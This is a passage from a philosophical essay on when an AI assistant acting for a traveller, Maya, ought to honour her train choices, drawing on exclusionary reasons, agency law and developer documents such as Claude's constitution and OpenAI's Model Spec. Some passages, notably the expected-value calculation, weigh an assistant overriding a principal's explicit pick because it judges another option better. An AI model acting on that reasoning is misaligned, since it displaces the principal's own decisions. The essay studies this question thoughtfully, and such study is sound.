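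The other two sources are less mysterious. If Maya dislikes having her picks overridden, or if her sister has arranged to meet the 9:40, the assistant has an ordinary reason not to override her pick.

### Five cases

Some cases can distinguish these explanations. In each of them, Maya is on a long flight, and the assistant has to buy a ticket before she lands. (If it could reach her, it should ask her on any sensible view.) As before, having her pick honoured is worth 0.2 to her. She has made no plans that depend on either train.

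1. *A small saving.* Maya asked for the 9:40. The assistant then finds that the 10:10 has become cheaper, by an amount worth 0.1 to her.
2. *A pick she never voiced.* She asked for "a morning train". Her calendar, which the assistant can read, has the 9:40 written in it, and her alarm is set to match. The fares are equal.
3. *A pick she has forgotten.* She asked for the 9:40 on Monday. On Thursday she wrote to a friend, copying in the assistant, that she still hadn't chosen a train. The fares are equal.
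4. *A pick she has withdrawn.* She asked for the 9:40, then wrote just before take-off, "Make it the 10:10 instead," without saying why. The fares are equal.
5. *A mistaken tie.* She asked for the 9:40 because she believed the two trains were equally good. In fact the 10:10 had always been the faster one, by an amount worth 0.5 to her.

Each column of the table shows which train the assistant should book if a pick's authority comes only from the source named at the top. The first two columns assume that an instruction or an intention excludes small savings from consideration.

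| Case | Instruction | Intention | Preference for being obeyed | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small saving | 9:40 | 9:40 | 9:40 | 10:10 |
| Never voiced | Either | 9:40 | 9:40, if she cares about unspoken picks | Either |
| Forgotten | 9:40 | Either | 9:40, if she cares about picks she has forgotten | Either |
| Withdrawn | 10:10 | 10:10 | 10:10 | Either |
| Mistaken tie | 9:40, unless her request assumed a tie | 9:40, unless her intention did | 10:10 | 10:10 |

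Reliance explains the least. It gives the assistant no reason to follow a pick that no other plans depend on, and when other plans do depend on the pick, it can give the wrong answer in the fourth case. Suppose Maya's sister has arranged to meet the 9:40, and this is worth 2 to Maya. An assistant that considered only reliance would then book the 9:40 even after Maya had told it not to. Her sister's plans are a good reason to warn Maya before booking, but they don't cancel her new instruction. People may well take reliance into account, but it can't be what gives Maya's pick authority, because it can count against her latest pick.

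The other three sources agree about the withdrawn pick, and I think most readers will too. This is surprising, given how much philosophers disagree about the driver who switches roads at Page Mill Road. Altner's rule about new information implies that Maya made a mistake in reconsidering. Even if she did, the assistant should not hold her to Monday's pick, because any requirement to follow through applies to the person whose plan it is.

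When Maya picks a train without telling the assistant, her intention is more specific than her instruction. Either train satisfies a request for "a morning train", so the instruction doesn't explain why booking the 10:10 would be poor service when the calendar shows the 9:40. A defender of instructions could answer that the calendar helps the assistant interpret the request. But then the assistant is using her words to find out what she has settled on, so her intention is part of the reason to book the 9:40.

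The case where Maya forgets her pick slightly favours the view that her instruction, rather than her intention, binds the assistant. She no longer intends to take the 9:40, but she never told the assistant to disregard her request. Booking the 9:40 seems safer, although if the assistant booked the 10:10, it is hard to say what she could complain about, since she would have to be reminded of her pick before she could object.

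In the last case, Maya really did pick, because she preferred neither train given what she believed. Whether her request still has authority depends on what it covered. "Book the 9:40" might mean "book it whatever you find out", or it might mean "they're the same, so book that one". On the second reading, she wasn't deciding what to do if one train was faster, so the assistant can book the faster one without disobeying her. The same reading is possible in the first case, since the fares were equal when she asked. It is more plausible that she meant the assistant to ignore a small saving than a mistake about the whole comparison, but the line between them is not sharp.

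### Could a preference for being obeyed explain it all?

The results in the third column of the table are good, and explaining them requires no new kind of reason. The assistant honours Maya's picks because she likes it to. This preference supplies a content-independent reason, since the 0.2 is added to whichever train she names. A critic could conclude that a pick has authority only because the principal prefers to have her picks honoured.

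If being obeyed is worth 0.2, a larger saving outweighs it, and setting a higher value only raises the saving needed. An exclusionary reason stops the assistant from counting the saving, whatever its size, so it still books the 9:40.

Raising the value of being obeyed can also make the assistant comply when the principal would want it to switch. Suppose Maya's request rules out second-guessing her about price but not about comfort. She wants the assistant to ignore a saving worth 0.3, but to switch if the 9:40 has no seats left and standing would be 0.25 worse for her. No single fixed value gives both results, because it would have to be more than 0.3 for the first and less than 0.25 for the second. An exclusionary reason that covers only price gives both, as long as the ordinary reason to comply is worth less than 0.25.

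A better answer for the critic is to give Maya more complicated preferences. Perhaps she prefers that the assistant never use price to override her, whatever the amount. That reproduces the exclusion exactly, but only by making it one of her preferences. It also makes her authority depend on how much she minds. If a customer orders the tomato soup but likes the leek soup equally and wouldn't mind a swap, a waiter who brings the leek because it is slightly fresher has still got the order wrong. A customer at the next table may care passionately about what the first one eats, but that gives the waiter no reason to obey the second customer.

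A defender of preferences can say that the rule about orders exists because waiters are bad at guessing. Suppose an assistant overrides a pick for a saving worth 0.1, but with probability *p* it has missed something worth 2, such as a friend who will be on the 9:40. The expected gain from overriding is:

(1 − *p*) × 0.1 − *p* × 2

If the assistant misses something one time in ten, the result is −0.11, so it should follow her picks and ignore small savings. If it misses something one time in a hundred, the result is +0.08, so it should override her. The two policies are equally good when *p* is about 1 in 21.

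Raz's own account of legitimate authority has a similar consequence. He held that a directive is legitimate if the people subject to it would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. The better an assistant gets at judging what serves Maya, the fewer of her instructions pass this test. Coordination is an exception. Even a skilled driver can't work out which side of an empty road is the right one until a legislature has picked a side. Similarly, once Maya has picked the 9:40, she will probably turn up for it. If her authority is explained by accountability, the problem doesn't arise, because her entitlement to decide doesn't depend on the assistant judging badly.

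Some philosophers accept that orders are special but explain this without exclusionary reasons. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that relations among first-order reasons can explain most of what exclusionary reasons are meant to explain. These relations include outweighing a reason and disabling it, which stops it from counting at all. A saving normally counts in favour of a ticket, but perhaps it gives the *assistant* no reason to switch once Maya has decided how to spend her own money. In the first case, this gives the same verdict as exclusion. For someone designing an assistant, whether a large enough saving can override the pick matters much more than which description is right.

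A pick can more easily bind an assistant when the options are incommensurable. Suppose Omar tells an assistant to accept the ship's offer, and the school then adds $2,000 to its own. Neither job is better even then, so the assistant can't argue that Omar's preferences now favour the school. His instruction can settle the question without having to exclude or outweigh any of his preferences.

### Instructions without a theory of intention

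The opposite worry is that this argument succeeds without showing that intention is more than belief and desire. If Maya's instruction gives the assistant its reason, a desire-belief theorist can accept everything about her authority. An instruction is something she says or writes, so an assistant can follow it whether her intention is a distinct state, a desire with a suitable belief, or something no one has yet proposed.

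Two variations support this. Suppose Maya hasn't decided whether to travel, but asks for a ticket on the 9:40 so that she has the option. The assistant should book it even though she doesn't intend to take the train. Now suppose she types "10:10" when she means "9:40", and the assistant can tell from the rest of her message. It should book the 9:40. The intention that matters here is her intention to *ask* for a particular train, not to travel on it, because the former helps to determine what her instruction was.

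The principal's intention can matter separately from her instruction only when she hasn't voiced her pick, and even that case doesn't show what an intention consists of. As with goal inference, a desire-belief theorist can say that the assistant is responding to a desire and a belief. Together, these may deserve more respect than a mere preference because they concern how she has decided to run her own Saturday. So a pick can have authority over an assistant without being evidence for Bratman's view, and Bratman could be right even if unspoken picks had no authority.

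### An agent's duty to follow instructions

Agency law, which is much older than AI assistants, covers people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". An agent therefore differs from a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit and may have to judge independently what is best for them. A principal can keep giving new instructions while the work goes on.

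Lists of an agent's duties usually treat obedience and good service as separate duties. LawShelf's *The Principal-Agent Relationship*, for example, lists a duty to comply with the principal's lawful instructions alongside a duty of care, competence and diligence. If obedience mattered only as a way of serving the principal well, the second duty would already cover it. LawShelf also describes a duty to make a reasonable attempt to give the principal relevant information. In the case of the small saving, these duties would require a human agent to tell Maya about the cheaper fare and, if she didn't change her instructions, buy the ticket she asked for.

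According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duty to Obey* (2016), an agent must generally obey reasonable directions about how to do the work. What is reasonable depends on trade customs, past dealings and the agreement between agent and principal. A lawyer may refuse to let a client dictate courtroom tactics, but an employer may prescribe uniforms. If a company chose navy over an equally suitable green for no reason, its staff would still have to wear navy, though the company does have a reason to want everyone in the same colour.

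Whether an unspoken pick binds the assistant is harder to settle. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if the principal's "manifestations" to the agent make it reasonable to think that the principal wants it done. So an intention that Maya kept entirely to herself would confer no authority. Conduct can count, though. Notes on jury instructions from the Colorado Judicial Branch cite cases in which the parties' conduct established that an agency existed. A calendar that Maya shares with her assistant for planning trips might be a manifestation to it, but a diary that the assistant came across by accident probably wouldn't be.

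The Restatement's test applies "at the time of taking action", which fits the withdrawn pick. It also refers to what the agent reasonably believes the principal *wishes*, so the original words aren't final. An agent who knows that Maya asked for the 9:40 only because she misread the timetable may no longer reasonably believe that she wants it. The test doesn't apply directly to AI assistants, because the Restatement's definition is about persons who consent to act for each other. As a comparison, it suggests that the principal's communications give the agent authority, and that the agent reads them as evidence of what she wants done.

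### What developers say about unexplained instructions

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude can follow instructions from operators "even if specific reasons aren't given". Operators are the businesses and developers who build products on Claude. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. A new employee given this rule would probably assume that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays. Claude should likewise follow an odd instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but should give less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do.

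This explains obedience to instructions whose reasons are hidden, which is different from obedience to instructions that have no reason. Suppose an operator picks "Best wishes" over "Kind regards" and tells Claude to end every message with it. There is no hidden reason for that phrase, but there may be a good reason to want the same phrase every time, and an assistant that follows the instruction serves that reason.

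Users' picks fit better under the constitution's heading of autonomy. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. So the user's decision counts even when Claude thinks the alternative is better, and a choice between two trains is plainly within Maya's purview. But Claude is also supposed to balance autonomy with the user's immediate desires, deeper goals and wellbeing. Balancing sounds more like giving a pick great weight than like excluding the reasons against it, though the bug example is closer to exclusion.

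OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should understand what people actually want, not just follow their instructions word for word. An assistant could read this as a reason to book the cheaper train because Maya would have wanted it.

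The Spec guards against that. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may point out what a user has overlooked, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. The small saving fits this almost exactly, because the assistant may be nearly certain that Maya would take the cheaper train if she knew about it, but she hasn't decided to. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when a new opportunity comes up that they might want. That rule helps less when Maya is on a plane and may not be able to answer before the fare expires.

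OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In earlier tests, it measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those tests covered all of an older version of the Spec, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would treat an arbitrary pick.

The new Spec also has a section on memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers it the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. Mowshowitz summarises its advice as adjusting to what the model knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. Under that advice, an assistant could use a calendar entry to work out which morning train Maya means, but it would not treat her pick of the 9:40 last month as her pick for this month.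 An assistant with memory can also remember a pick after the person who made it has forgotten. Once Maya lands, it can remind her that she asked for the 9:40, and she can keep to that or pick again.
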